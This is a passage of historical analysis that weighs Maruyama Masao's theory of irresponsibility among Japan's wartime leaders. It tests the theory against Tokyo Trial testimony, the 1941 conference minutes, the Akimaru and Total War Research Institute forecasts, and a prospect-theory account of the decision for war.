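The suspects behaved very differently. General Mazaki Jinzaburō, who Ushimura says was secretly behind the attempted coup of February 1936, insisted over several sessions that he was a minor figure with no part in the course of the war, and the prosecutors dropped him from their list. Hirota, the former premier and foreign minister, freely explained the inner workings of Japanese politics to them and kept saying that he bore responsibility and did not mean to avoid it. They charged him, and he offered nothing in his own defence at the trial. He was one of the seven men the court condemned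 to death. Ushimura infers from Hirota's behaviour that he chose this course knowing where it would lead.

If Ushimura has read Mazaki and Hirota correctly, the process rewarded evasion and punished frankness. It also gave readers of the trial record a poor impression of Hirota, because they could easily mistake his silence for a sign that he had something to hide. A national habit of mind can hardly explain why the two men behaved differently, since they had served the same state in the same years and faced the same prosecutors.

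John Fihelly of the US Justice Department conducted all 51 of Tōjō's interrogation sessions between mid-January and 28 March, some of which lasted about six hours. Ushimura says that Tōjō held nothing back and sometimes told Fihelly more than he had asked. In the first session Fihelly raised the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, in which Japan had promised to respect China's territory, and the pact of 1928 that outlawed war as an instrument of national policy. Tōjō said he had known that Japan signed both. Fihelly then asked why Japan had not respected Chinese territory and why it had begun hostilities in Manchuria.

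Tōjō rejected the premise. He said the Japanese had seen Manchuria, the war in China and the war with the United States as self-defence, and that the emperor's rescript declaring war had explained this clearly. He added that Britain, France and almost every other country that had signed the 1928 pact had gone to war by 1939, also claiming self-defence. He granted that Japan should have respected the Nine-Power Treaty in spirit, but said that the Japanese people had disliked it. He asked to explain why, and Fihelly let him.

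In September 1931 Tōjō was a colonel in charge of a section at the army general staff, and he could credibly have told Fihelly that Manchuria was not his decision. Instead he defended the whole policy, which supports Ushimura's view. But he also avoided saying who made the policy. When Fihelly asked why Japan attacked, Tōjō cited public opinion and an imperial rescript, and did not name anyone who had weighed the treaties against the advantages of attacking and decided to attack.

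On 6 May 1946 Tojo pleaded not guilty to every count. This was consistent with what he had told Fihelly, because someone who believes a war was lawful can accept responsibility for it and still deny that it was a crime. Maruyama wrote mostly about political responsibility for the war, so he had no good reason to hold a not guilty plea against anyone.

### Reasons to doubt the testimony

The prosecution accused the defendants of a conspiracy to wage aggressive war. A conspiracy required a common plan, so the defence tried to show that Japan's leaders had never agreed for long enough to have one. In an opening statement, William Logan, Kido's American lawyer, explained why each cabinet had fallen. When the court questioned whether such evidence mattered, Okamoto, one of the Japanese lawyers, replied that there had been "no political basis upon which the alleged conspiracy could have been formed".

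The defence lawyers' account of quarrelling ministries and short-lived cabinets resembles Maruyama's, but it was also the account most likely to get their clients acquitted. Cabinets certainly fell often, and that can be established without the defendants' testimony, but the reasons they gave for it should be treated with more caution. When the defence witness Mitarai Tatsuomi testified about the collapse of the Hiranuma cabinet in 1939, a prosecutor put it to him that his only testimony about the cause was the official statement the cabinet had issued on resigning.

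A defendant's claim that he had privately opposed a policy has the same weakness. It separated him from the alleged plan, and a private opinion is hard to disprove. Admitting that he had gone along anyway did him little harm, because the prosecutors had documents showing that he had served the policy. "I was against it, but it was already settled" was about the best account a reluctant minister could give, whether or not it was true.

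Lawyers also helped the accused prepare their statements. Kido had one American lawyer and three Japanese ones, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Marquis Kōichi Kido*. The court expected witnesses to keep to the question. Ushimura notes that the presiding judge would have cut off any defendant who brought up the atomic bombs, because the Allies' conduct was not on trial. Some answers may look evasive in the transcript only because the judges did not want fuller ones. The judges also rejected some defence evidence, which is now in print, and Ushimura recommends reading it alongside the proceedings.

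Most of the lawyers questioned witnesses through interpreters. Yamamoto's reply about the Co-Prosperity Sphere does not quite fit the question, and the English alone does not show whether he or the interpreter was being vague. The proceedings exist in both languages, so a reader of Japanese can check what a Japanese witness said. But the question may have changed in translation before the witness heard it.

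Some of the most important potential witnesses never testified. Most of the army defendants had made their careers in administration at the War Ministry rather than in the general staff. Of the two deputy chiefs of staff from around the start of the war, Tsukada Osamu died in a wartime air crash, and a Dutch military court tried and executed Tanabe Moritake. Ushimura warns against concluding from their absence that the prosecutors deliberately spared the general staff. But War Ministry officials who said that operations had been the staff's business were often telling the truth, and few people left in court could say that they had made those decisions themselves.

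The defendants also had reason to protect the emperor, whom the Allies had not charged. Tōjō's testimony about the emperor's will is the best-known example of their doing so. This further weakens the comparison with Nuremberg, where the defendants could blame Hitler because he was dead. A Japanese minister could not pass responsibility upwards without accusing a living sovereign, so he had to blame a colleague, another department or the course of events. Maruyama attributed such answers to the mentality of the ruling class, but the emperor's position in 1946 would have produced many of them anyway.

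Kido's diary, which the prosecutors used as a main source against the accused, was one check on the testimony. Its entries, written at the time, could contradict a defendant who claimed to have opposed a policy. Claims that agree with such notes deserve more trust than those that rest on a defendant's memory.

### What remains of Maruyama's reading

Ushimura has seriously weakened Maruyama's contrast between the characters of the Nazi and Japanese leaders. One sentence from Göring cannot represent the Nazi leadership, and Hirota and Tōjō do not fit the portrait of small men hiding behind their official positions. Ushimura's separate charge that Maruyama tampered with quotations has to be tested by checking each quotation against the record. Even if all of them are accurate, a few selected answers from a trial of two and a half years would be weak evidence of what was typical.

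Maruyama can still point to a difference between what the German and Japanese defendants said. The Germans whom Jackson mocked disputed their own guilt, but they had no doubt that somebody had decided, and they all named Hitler, which left the responsibility with him. Japanese ministers and soldiers each pointed to the other's office, so responsibility may end up with nobody. Ushimura calls both defences refuge in jurisdiction, which passes over the part of Maruyama's theory that concerns institutions. The contrast is not perfect, since Göring also put part of the blame on Himmler, the head of a rival organisation, though in his account Hitler still gave the order.

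The defendants had many reasons to describe the Japanese state this way after the war, so their testimony cannot prove that it worked like this before the war. Evidence from people who were not on trial is more useful. Ushimura quotes the American ambassador Joseph Grew's diary entry for 20 October 1941, two days after Tōjō formed his cabinet. Grew observed that Tōjō, unlike earlier premiers from the army, was still a serving general. He took this to mean that the army was openly accepting responsibility for Japan's policy and conduct, which it had stubbornly refused to do in recent years.

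Grew faced no charges, and his remark that the army had earlier refused to accept responsibility supports Maruyama. He also hoped that Tōjō could restrain the army's extremists, and thought a more cautious government might follow. He was wrong about that, but if he was right that the army had now accepted responsibility, it did so just before the weeks in which Japan's leaders decided on war with the United States.

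## What the minutes of the 1941 conferences show

Officials wrote the conference records before the war, when none of them expected a trial. The records are therefore better evidence than the courtroom testimony, though they are far from neutral. No official record survives for several of the most important meetings. The fullest notes come from the Sugiyama Memo, an army general staff file named after the chief of staff, and the Confidential War Diary, kept by army officers at Imperial General Headquarters. Historians therefore know much of what the navy and the Foreign Ministry said only through the army. According to JACAR, the Memo's record of the 12 October 1941 meeting focuses on Tōjō's speech. Neither chief of staff attended that meeting, so the account probably came from Tōjō himself.

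The navy's account has its own bias. Rear Admiral Tomioka Sadatoshi, who had headed the operations section at Imperial General Headquarters, compiled *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* from official documents and private records. Where he had no record of a debate, he relied on Tōjō's testimony at the Tokyo Trial. The tribunal also had gaps in its records. UNWCC's *Reel 158 Transcript of proceedings for the IMTFE Japanese conferences* (2023), an index to the conference papers in evidence, refers readers to the interrogations of Tōjō, Nagano and Tōgō for the names of those who attended Liaison Conferences after 21 July 1941. The Sugiyama Memo was not published until 1967, long after Maruyama had worked out his theory.

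The minutes are good evidence for the wording of a policy, the options discussed and the order of events. They are weaker evidence for motives, because ministers spoke in front of rivals, who reported the remarks to their own staffs. A minister who kept quiet may have agreed, or he may have wanted to keep a damaging admission out of an army file.

### The outline of July 1940

On 27 July 1940, five days after Konoe formed his second cabinet, the Liaison Conference adopted an outline of policy for a changing world. Germany had just beaten France and the Netherlands, whose colonies in Southeast Asia had the oil and rubber Japan needed. The outline endorsed an advance to the south, possibly by force, but was vague about which countries Japan was prepared to fight.

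The army general staff was ready to fight Britain if that would hasten Britain's defeat, and it thought Japan could keep the United States out. The navy insisted that war with Britain would bring in the Americans, and it regarded war with them as unthinkable. But it welcomed the outline because a southern policy justified building more ships. The two services could agree on a southern policy as long as they left open how far Japan would go. When they had to act, they settled for increasing Japan's influence in French Indochina and Thailand by means short of war.

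The judges at Tokyo saw much more purpose in the papers of that summer. In *The Pacific War*, a chapter of their judgment, they listed six decisions and drafts from July to October 1940. They concluded that Japan had by then settled on occupying Singapore, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, while trying to avoid war with the United States. Japan did have this ambition, but two of the six papers were Foreign Office drafts, and the services had no plan to match them. When the Privy Council asked the service ministers in September 1940 how they would fight America, the ministers answered evasively. By March 1941 the navy staff had completed only "an extremely rough study" of total war against Britain and the United States, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*.

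In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* (2022), the historian Moriyama Atsushi explains why the Liaison Conference produced so many papers of this kind. Since a single dissenting minister could bring down the cabinet, officials wrote both-sides documents, with contradictory sentences that included each side of an argument. They also used long-winded prose to postpone deciding disputed points, a practice Moriyama calls "nondecision". Everyone could then sign, and the argument later resumed over what the paper meant.

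### The policy of 2 July 1941

By June 1941 the army and navy wanted bases in southern Indochina, but the foreign minister, Matsuoka, refused to move towards a military agreement until they had a plan to capture Singapore, which he seems to have known they were not ready to attempt. The services responded by writing a readiness to fight Britain and the United States into their own proposal. Germany then invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. Some in the army general staff wanted to attack the Soviets from the east, but the navy firmly opposed it. Matsuoka abruptly dropped his demand for a Singapore plan and began to advocate attacking the Soviet Union.

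The policy that the Imperial Conference adopted on 2 July gave all of them something they wanted. Japan would settle the war in China, advance south and, "depending upon the situation", settle the northern question as well. *Period of Tension* prints the clauses with a commentary that shows how far they cancelled one another out. Under clause 2, Japan would prepare for war with Britain and the United States and not hesitate to declare it, but clause 5 left the time and method of using force to be decided later. Clause 3 allowed an attack on the Soviet Union if Germany's campaign went well, but clause 4, a reminder from the navy, forbade anything in the north that would disturb preparations against Britain and America.

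Even the boldest phrase, about not hesitating to go to war, has more than one explanation. Tomioka's commentary treats it as really aimed at Britain, whereas Moriyama calls it a bluff to win over Matsuoka. Both agree that the policy was not a decision to fight the United States. Moriyama doubts that anyone could have told from the document what Japan intended to do.

Under the decision, the army nevertheless began calling up half a million men for a possible war with the Soviet Union, and Japanese troops entered southern Indochina at the end of July. Sugiyama had warned the conference that the move south might damage relations with Washington. But most of the leaders expected a limited reaction, and Tomioka reports that they put the chance of an economic break at 50 percent or less. They were surprised when the Americans froze Japan's assets and the oil stopped.

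The policy also did harm abroad. Matsuoka telegraphed a shortened version to Japan's embassies, leaving out the most warlike language. American codebreakers did not read it until early August, just as Konoe was proposing to meet President Roosevelt. The US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, concluded that Japan had already decided to expand southwards and that the invitation was "merely a blind". He read the text as a plan because he did not know that officials in Tokyo had made it vague so that they could agree among themselves.

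### The policy of 6 September

The next policy began as a navy draft. Its main aim was to complete preparations for war. It mentioned using force if diplomacy failed, but it was unclear whether the senior admirals meant to go that far. The army staff saw a chance to push national policy towards war. The two services took a joint text to the Liaison Conference on 3 September, and the Imperial Conference adopted it three days later.

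The University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, a tentative translation among the tribunal's papers, has three clauses. Under the first, Japan would complete its preparations towards the latter part of October, "under the resolve to risk a war" with America, Britain and the Netherlands. Under the second, it would meanwhile pursue its claims by diplomacy, within limits set by an appendix. The third stated that if there was no prospect by early October of obtaining those claims, Japan "will forthwith decide upon war".

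English versions of these clauses differ in strength. *Period of Tension* translates the opening phrase as "determined to face a war", while JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference* summarises it as a resolve to make war. The monographs sometimes give other dates, but JACAR and the tribunal's translation both give late October for the preparations and early October for the decision.

The navy could accept the policy because of its first clause. *Shift of Emphasis* explains that the services could not prepare in earnest without the emperor's sanction, and that the mobilisation plan had assumed a war against only one country. The clause gave the navy the authority it needed to requisition ships and materials without requiring the admirals to say that they wanted to use them.

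The army valued the deadline and the terms in the appendix. Under these terms, the United States and Britain were to close the Burma Road, the supply route to the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek, stop all aid to him, restore trade with Japan, and not strengthen their forces in the Far East. In return, Japan would promise not to use Indochina as a base for attacking any neighbour except China, to leave Indochina after a just peace, and to respect the neutrality of the Philippines. It would withdraw the troops it had sent for the war in China, except those that a new agreement with the Chinese allowed to stay.

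Konoe and the Foreign Ministry relied on the second clause, and they had some reason for hope. On 28 August Roosevelt had responded favourably to the idea of a summit and discussed where to hold it. Nobody had defined a "prospect" of success, so Konoe could expect to argue about that when the time came. At the conference he described war as "the last means of self-defense". The emperor, who read out a poem about peace, appeared to want diplomacy to come first. Tomioka maintains that the government still placed more hope in the talks than in war.

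Every party could thus find its own policy in the document, but war preparations required only orders, while negotiations on the appendix's terms could succeed only if Washington abandoned China.

The staffs wanted most of the southern campaign finished by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked, so it had to start by mid-November. To meet that date, Sugiyama and Nagano sent the government a joint letter on 24 September, the day after the first troop transports sailed, demanding a decision by 15 October.

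The third clause put the burden of proof on the diplomats. To continue the talks past the deadline, Konoe had to persuade his colleagues that the talks would succeed, which depended on the Americans, while nobody had to prove that a war would succeed. Any delay in Washington also counted against him. In its memorandum of 2 October, the United States refused a summit without prior agreement on the main issues and didn't indicate when agreement might come. Two days later Konoe, the foreign minister Toyoda and the navy minister, Admiral Oikawa Koshirō, tried to soften Japan's terms. Tōjō refused, and both staffs held to the deadline. Asking for more time now meant asking to set aside a decision that the emperor had sanctioned.

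### The meeting at Konoe's house

Konoe made his last attempt on 12 October, when he invited Toyoda, Tōjō, Oikawa and Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the Planning Board, to his house. *Period of Tension* prints minutes by the chief cabinet secretary, Tomita. In them, Tōjō begins by saying that the talks have no chance, mainly because of the troops in China. Oikawa says that Japan stands at a crossroads. He argues that if it chooses diplomacy, it must give up the idea of war for years and not change course halfway. He leaves the choice to the prime minister.

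Konoe asked Toyoda about the prospects, and Toyoda replied that he could not commit himself with confidence. Konoe said that he was confident. Tōjō objected that he could not persuade Imperial General Headquarters with such a subjective view, and Oikawa agreed. Konoe then said that if the others insisted on war, "I cannot take the responsibility for it." Tōjō answered that Konoe had been present at the Imperial Conference and had agreed to open hostilities when diplomacy became hopeless. The policy had provided only that Japan would decide on war if that happened, but five weeks after the conference Tōjō was already treating the decision as made.

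Toyoda is more hopeful in the Sugiyama Memo, the army's record, than in Tomita's account, and tells the others that there is room for agreement on stationing troops. Tomita worked for Konoe, and his account presents the prime minister as the only confident advocate of peace, while the army's presents Tōjō as the one man defending an agreed policy. In both accounts, and in Tōjō's later testimony, Oikawa declines to choose, so that part is probably accurate.

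Oikawa's conduct angered his colleagues. According to JACAR's summary of the Confidential War Diary, Konoe accused him of a "complete avoidance of responsibility". Konoe's own advice, to do whatever one had confidence in, was called "irresponsible nonsense". Army officers kept the diary, so some of the harsh language may be their own.

Tōjō proposed a paper, and everyone at the meeting approved it. Negotiations would continue and preparations for military operations would stop, but any settlement had to leave the stationing of troops unchanged, preserve what Japan had gained in China, and come within the time set by the high command. Konoe gained a halt to the preparations, but Tōjō's conditions made it pointless because the Americans objected most to the troops in China.

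### Why the navy minister would not say no

Konoe badly needed Oikawa to say that the navy could not fight the United States, because the army could hardly have insisted on a Pacific war after that. No record of the meeting gives Oikawa's reasons for holding back, but his position suggests several.

The navy had based its claims to money and materials on preparing for war with Britain and America. When Konoe formed his third cabinet in July, Oikawa agreed to stay on condition that the cabinet complete those preparations and give more weight to the navy's share. Every year the navy had submitted a plan to the emperor for defeating the American fleet. Admitting in October that it could not win would have raised doubts about what the ships were for and whether the plans had ever been honest.

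He would also have had to contradict his own chief of staff. On 7 October Nagano told Sugiyama that the navy could not agree to prolong hopeless talks, because it would lose the initiative by waiting. *Shift of Emphasis* explains that Nagano wanted the army to reveal its intentions on withdrawing from China. A week later Tōjō complained that the navy had still not decided whether to fight. Each service was waiting for the other to make the admission that would have justified peace, and whichever made it would have taken the blame for a national retreat.

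Leaving the matter to the prime minister spared Oikawa all this and was constitutionally respectable. But Konoe could not give the army orders, so Oikawa was handing the choice to a man who could not enforce it. Maruyama would rightly have called this refuge in jurisdiction. Yet explaining it does not require a special mentality, because a navy minister in Oikawa's place had good selfish reasons to do the same. Oikawa had also supported softer terms on 4 October, and his remark about the crossroads stated the choice more clearly than anything else said on the 12th, so he understood the decision but did not want the navy to make it.

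### Konoe's fall and the October review

On the morning of 14 October Konoe appealed to Tōjō to "give in for a time" over China, according to *The Decision for War*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the Pacific war. Tōjō refused. In cabinet that day he argued that a government unable to carry out the policy of 6 September ought to take responsibility and resign. That night he sent Konoe a message proposing to "declare insolvent everything that has happened up to now" and reconsider the plans.

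Of the five, only Tōjō kept insisting that somebody was responsible for the September policy. But by taking responsibility he meant leaving office, which would pass the choice between war and peace to whoever came next. Tomioka wrote that Konoe's cabinet "evaded its responsibility" by resigning with the question open, and that it left behind the occupation of southern Indochina, the embargo and the war preparations as accomplished facts. *The Decision for War* suggests that the army, too, may have wanted to avoid responsibility when it proposed the imperial prince Higashikuni as the next prime minister.

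Tōjō got the post instead, with an instruction from the emperor to study the situation without regard to the September decision. The army general staff maintained that the instruction applied only to the government and that no review was necessary. The review went ahead anyway. From 23 to 30 October the Liaison Conference worked through eleven sets of questions, which it had divided among the ministries and staffs. Most were about how a war would go, but one was whether Japan could give up the idea of war and manage on synthetic oil, and another was what would happen to Japan's international position if it accepted the American memorandum of 2 October in full.

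The conference then had to choose among three plans. The first was to keep negotiating and patiently endure the consequences if the talks failed. The second was to break off the talks and fight at once. The third was to negotiate while preparing for war, and to go to war if diplomacy had not succeeded by the beginning of December.

The debate on 1 November lasted into the night. Nagano could not promise victory, but he repeated that it would be better to fight now than later. Tōgō, the new foreign minister, and Kaya Okinori, the finance minister, argued against him. Tōgō thought that things would improve if the American terms were eased even slightly and Japan accepted them. Suzuki and the new navy minister, Admiral Shimada Shigetarō, had favoured avoiding war when the review began, but changed sides after seeing more hopeful shipping forecasts. Kaya and Tōgō gave way last, and the conference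 adopted the third plan.

Tomioka had no official record of this debate and relied on the *Outline of Debates on Policy Governing Negotiations with United States*, part of Tōjō's trial testimony. Tōjō begins his summary of the case for the first plan by conceding that diplomacy probably could not break the deadlock unless the Americans changed their attitude. This opening may reflect his own lack of support for the plan.

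### The conferences of 5 November and 1 December

The Imperial Conference confirmed the new policy on 5 November. The policy's first clause described Japan as "now determined to wage war", and the forces were to be ready for action at the beginning of December. If negotiations succeeded by midnight at the start of 1 December, Japan would call the war off.

Japan's diplomats had two offers. Plan A dealt mainly with China. Japan would withdraw most of its troops from there within two years of a peace, but others would stay in parts of the north and on Hainan Island for "a necessary period", which *The Decision for War* puts at about twenty-five years by informal estimate. Plan B left most of the China question aside. Both sides would refrain from further armed advances in Southeast Asia, the United States would restore trade and supply oil, and Japan could offer to move its troops out of southern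 Indochina. Both plans contained real concessions, though Plan B also required the United States not to hinder Japan's efforts to make peace with China.

*The Decision for War* calls the November policy substantially the same as that of 6 September. Both combined talks with a deadline, but under the September policy, failed talks would have led to another decision. In November the leaders decided on war first, and only a diplomatic success could reverse that decision.

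The ministers who had opposed war now made the case for it. Tōgō told the conference that Japan could concede nothing more and that, if the talks failed, the only alternative was to go to war. Kaya, who had argued against Nagano four days earlier, said that Japan's finances could bear a long war. Hara, the president of the Privy Council, asked mainly about the campaign, such as how long it would take and what would happen if the Soviet Union entered the war. He concluded that war appeared inevitable. It is unclear from the minutes whether Kaya had changed his mind or was defending the policy because it had been adopted, as Maruyama's theory of submission to accomplished facts would predict.

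The American answer reached Tokyo on 27 November, during a Liaison Conference. Tōjō's *Relating to Japan's Decision to go to War*, another extract from his testimony, describes everyone as dumbfounded by its severity. No official record of the meeting is available to check this, and Tōjō was arguing in court that the war was one of self-defence. The conference decided that day that war was inevitable. Two days later, when the government consulted the former premiers, Konoe asked why Japan could not carry on "with broken economic relations but without war". Tōjō answered that this would end in "gradual impoverishment". They were again arguing about the first plan, which the Liaison Conference had rejected nearly four weeks earlier.

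The whole cabinet attended the Imperial Conference of 1 December. The paper presented there stated that negotiations had failed and that Japan would go to war. Hara asked whether the Americans, in demanding that Japan leave China, meant Manchuria as well. Tōgō replied that he was not sure but believed so. Manchuria was the possession Japan's leaders were least willing to give up, but Hara did not pursue the point. He asked for thorough plans to care for people bombed out of their homes, then warned that a long war would be extremely difficult and said that he was "compelled" to consent because there was no alternative.

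In a closing speech Tōjō promised to suspend operations if the Americans gave way in time, and spoke of what the country would do "if His Majesty decides on war". *Shift of Emphasis* takes those words from his trial testimony, so they are poor evidence of how he saw the emperor's role in 1941. The promise is credible, because the navy's orders provided for the fleet to turn back if there was a settlement. Everyone present signed the papers, though no cabinet member except the war and navy ministers officially knew of the plan to attack Pearl Harbor.

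### Postponement or choice

Moriyama's account fits the papers of July 1940 and July 1941 very well. It also fits most of the September policy, since the army, the navy and Konoe all put off deciding whether Japan would fight. It helps explain how war came nearer while they delayed. Each paper let the services take the next practical step, and each step, from the bases in Indochina to the troop movements of September, left fewer options for the following meeting.

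November 1941 is much harder for Maruyama to explain. The leaders spent a week studying what war would involve and whether Japan could do without it. They then debated three plans, one of which was to remain at peace even if the talks failed. Kaya and Tōgō argued against war before all the main decision-makers. On the opposing reading, these men made a decision in the ordinary sense. *The Decision for War* presents them as people who thought the gamble of war better than a disgraceful peace. The unanimity rule had made ministers very cautious earlier, but it also meant that Tōgō or Kaya could have brought the cabinet down by refusing to agree. Since neither did, each shares responsibility for the choice.

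In Moriyama's defense, the winning plan was itself a compromise. It gave Tōgō another month for diplomacy and the staffs a date for war, so the conference did not have to choose outright between the first plan and the second. The conference also put off some major questions. It did not adopt a plan for ending the war until 13 November, eight days after the Imperial Conference had approved going to war, and that plan depended heavily on Germany and Italy defeating Britain.

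But a compromise can still be a decision if everyone knows what will happen under it. In September the navy could sign without agreeing to fight, because the policy called for another decision later. Nobody who signed in November could honestly have claimed that he had not agreed to fight, because the text named the enemies, the month and the only event that would stop the war. When that event did not occur, Japan attacked. The men of the Liaison Conference therefore meet two of the conditions for owning a decision, since together they had the authority to choose and used it. The third condition, having to answer for the choice, is more doubtful, since only the emperor could judge his ministers and he had sanctioned the policy himself.

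## Forecasts and coded transcripts as evidence of a deliberate gamble

When Japan's leaders chose war in November 1941, they had forecasts from economists, trainee officials and government planners, none of whom promised victory in a long war with the United States. On the strongest reading of this evidence, the leaders knew the odds and gambled, which would make it hard to say that nobody chose the war.

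### What the leaders knew

The army had started studying this question two years earlier. In September 1939 Akimaru Jirō, a lieutenant colonel in the army's accounting branch, joined the War Ministry, where Colonel Iwakuro Hideo ordered him to set up a unit for economic warfare. Soviet forces had just beaten the Kwantung Army at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border, and Iwakuro wanted to prepare for a possible war with Britain and the United States. According to Makino Kuniaki's *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論*, the unit was to find the weakest point in each likely enemy's economy and work out how long Japan's own could last. Akimaru recruited economists from rival schools of thought. The central figure was Arisawa Hiromi, an expert on war economies who was free to do the work because his university had suspended him in 1938, after the police arrested a group of left-wing professors.

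The Akimaru Agency judged that Britain was vulnerable to shipping losses, but that American production could make up for them. *Report on German Economic Capacity for War by the Akimaru Agency* (Makino 2014) reproduces the full conclusion of the agency's study of Germany, which predicted that German strength would peak in 1941 and decline from 1942. The forecast mattered because Tokyo's plan for ending the war depended on Germany defeating Britain. Arisawa later said that Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, found no fault with the agency's analysis but ordered the copies burnt because its conclusion went against national policy. Makino has since found several of the reports, so either someone disobeyed the order or the story was exaggerated.

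Another warning came from the Total War Research Institute, a school the government opened in the autumn of 1940 for promising men from the ministries, the services and private firms. In the summer of 1941, about thirty-five of its students formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would win the opening battles, lose merchant ships faster than it could replace them, and eventually be defeated. They presented this result to Konoe and Tōjō in late August, about ten days before the Imperial Conference of 6 September. Participants recalled Tōjō replying that it was only an exercise on paper, and that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904 either.

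The official estimates were more hopeful. On 5 November Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the Planning Board, told the Imperial Conference that if Japan captured the Dutch oilfields, its oil stocks would fall to 2.55 million kilolitres by the end of the first year of war and to 150,000, less than a fortnight's supply, by the end of the second, and then recover slightly. Civilian industry needed three million tons of shipping. Suzuki expected Japan to lose between 800,000 and a million tons a year and to build about 600,000, which he thought would be enough, but the Americans sank nearly four million tons in 1944 alone.

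Everyone at that conference, including the emperor, heard Suzuki's figures. They indicated that Japan could fight for about three years if little went wrong, but did not cover how the war would end. Konoe and Tōjō had heard the students' forecast that Japan would lose, but the conference that approved the war was told that Japan could hold out. A minister who trusted Suzuki's figures was still gambling, but he had reason to think his odds were better than the students had forecast.

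### Why fight a stronger country

The historian Richard Smethurst (2020), in *Planning for War*, argues that the army's elite staff officers "knew they could not win the war, but went to war anyway". The Army War College had trained them to compare economies, and in the late 1930s the United States had nine times Japan's manufacturing output and almost five times its gross domestic product. Smethurst attributes their choice to resentment of the Western empires, a wish for a strong state run from the top, and faith that Japanese courage could make up for America's industrial advantage. From 1909 until 1945 the army's manuals made the bayonet charge its main tactic. Officers credited such charges with the victory over Russia in 1905, although Smethurst thinks loans raised in London, Paris and New York probably did more.

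These explanations undercut his main claim, because an officer who believed that courage could overcome greater industrial strength did not know he would lose. Smethurst writes both that the officers knew of Japan's weakness "at some level" and that they "seemingly misunderstood" it. He is more convincing on who made the decisions. Junior officers started the crises of 1928, 1931 and 1937 without orders, but he finds that plots from below almost disappeared after the summer of 1937, and that top political and military leaders made the moves that led to Pearl Harbor. If so, Maruyama's outlaws had either dropped out of decision-making or, like Tōjō and Itagaki, risen to high office. Smethurst goes too far in leaving finance ministers out of these decisions, since Kaya argued against war in the debate of 1 November.

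Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, puts more weight on the alternatives Japan's leaders faced. The American embargo had cut off 80 percent of Japan's oil requirements, and Washington would not restore trade until Japan left China and Indochina. The leaders could let the economy suffocate, give up their empire on the mainland, or fight. Record thinks that pride ruled out giving up the empire. They hoped to wear out the Americans' will to fight in a bloody island-by-island campaign, not to conquer the United States. Morton (1954), in *The Japanese Decision for War*, also emphasises Tokyo's expectation that Washington would negotiate rather than fight a prolonged war.

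On this account, the leaders could not learn from the economic forecasts whether they would lose, because they were betting on American resolve, which no economist had measured. But the forecasts gave them a reason to hurry. Saitō (2015) points out in *日米開戦の政治経済分析序説* that the American military budget was only 2.1 times Japan's when the war began, a much smaller gap than in steel or national product, because the United States had not yet converted its factories to war production.

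Not everyone in the high command agreed with the gamble. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the Combined Fleet, sent the carriers to Hawaii even though about two months before the attack he had predicted a war of several years that Japan could not sustain and concluded, "We must not start a war with so little chance of success."

Record's explanation leaves open a question that *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) raises about weak states in general. Weakness worsens a state's prospects in war as well as in peace, so why should it make the state more likely to choose war? Prospect theory offers a psychological answer.

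### Prospect theory and a toy example

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as a challenge to the standard model of rational choice. In that model, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. They found that people commonly break even the most basic rules of the model. In one experiment, far more people chose an operation when told that 90 percent of patients survived it than when told that 10 percent died.

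*The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi Tomonori, 2025), an article in the journal of Japan's naval staff college, introduces the theory with two choices about money. Most people prefer a certain gain of 900 dollars to a 90 percent chance of gaining 1,000, but prefer a 90 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars to a certain loss of 900. The two options in each choice have the same average result, but people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

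Kahneman and Tversky divided a choice into two stages: framing the options and then evaluating them. Framing includes setting a reference point from which to count gains and losses. This is usually a person's present position, but it can also be something they hope to have. In the second stage, each additional loss hurts less than the one before, so someone facing a large certain loss may risk a larger one for the chance of losing nothing. A loss also hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

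An example with invented numbers shows how this could favour war. Suppose Japan's position in 1941, including everything it has won in China, is worth 100 points. Peace under the embargo means a slow but certain decline to 36. War offers a 25 percent chance of keeping all 100 points and a 75 percent chance of ruin, worth 0. War leaves Japan with 25 points on average, so a leader who compares only averages chooses peace.

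Now let a gain feel like the square root of its size, and a loss like twice the square root of its size.

| Reference point | Peace under embargo | War | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (everything already won) | −2 × √64 = −16 | 0.75 × (−2 × √100) = −15 | War |
| 36 (the decline already accepted) | 0 | 0.25 × √64 + 0.75 × (−2 × √36) = −7 | Peace |

Both leaders have the same forecast and the same attitude to gains and losses. The first still includes past gains in his starting point, so he sees peace as a certain loss of 64 and war as a chance to avoid it. The second has written those gains off and sees war as a foolish risk to what is left. The first leader prefers war because losing 100 points does not feel much worse to him than losing 64. Loss aversion does not explain his choice, because the doubling of losses applies to both of his options.

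His preference for war is also fragile. If the chance of success were 15 percent, war would score −17 and he would choose peace. Under prospect theory, a desperate war therefore attracts someone with something to lose only if the odds look tolerable or the loss in peace feels enormous.

### What the coders counted

Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, tested this explanation on the conference transcripts. Using the leaders' statements from 2 July to 1 December 1941, they compared each speaker's reference point with the riskiness of the policy he recommended. The two were systematically associated, as prospect theory predicts. They concluded that the group had framed its options as a choice between losses and chose war to avoid losses that otherwise looked certain. According to Kobayashi, Levi and Whyte took the group's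 reference point to be the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere. Japan had not yet built that bloc, so the leaders would have counted a compromise as the loss of something they only hoped to have.

This association does not establish whether pessimism about peace came before support for war. A minister who already wanted war had reason to describe peace as ruin, since it was his best argument. The transcripts record what men said to persuade rivals, and the same few men made most of the statements.

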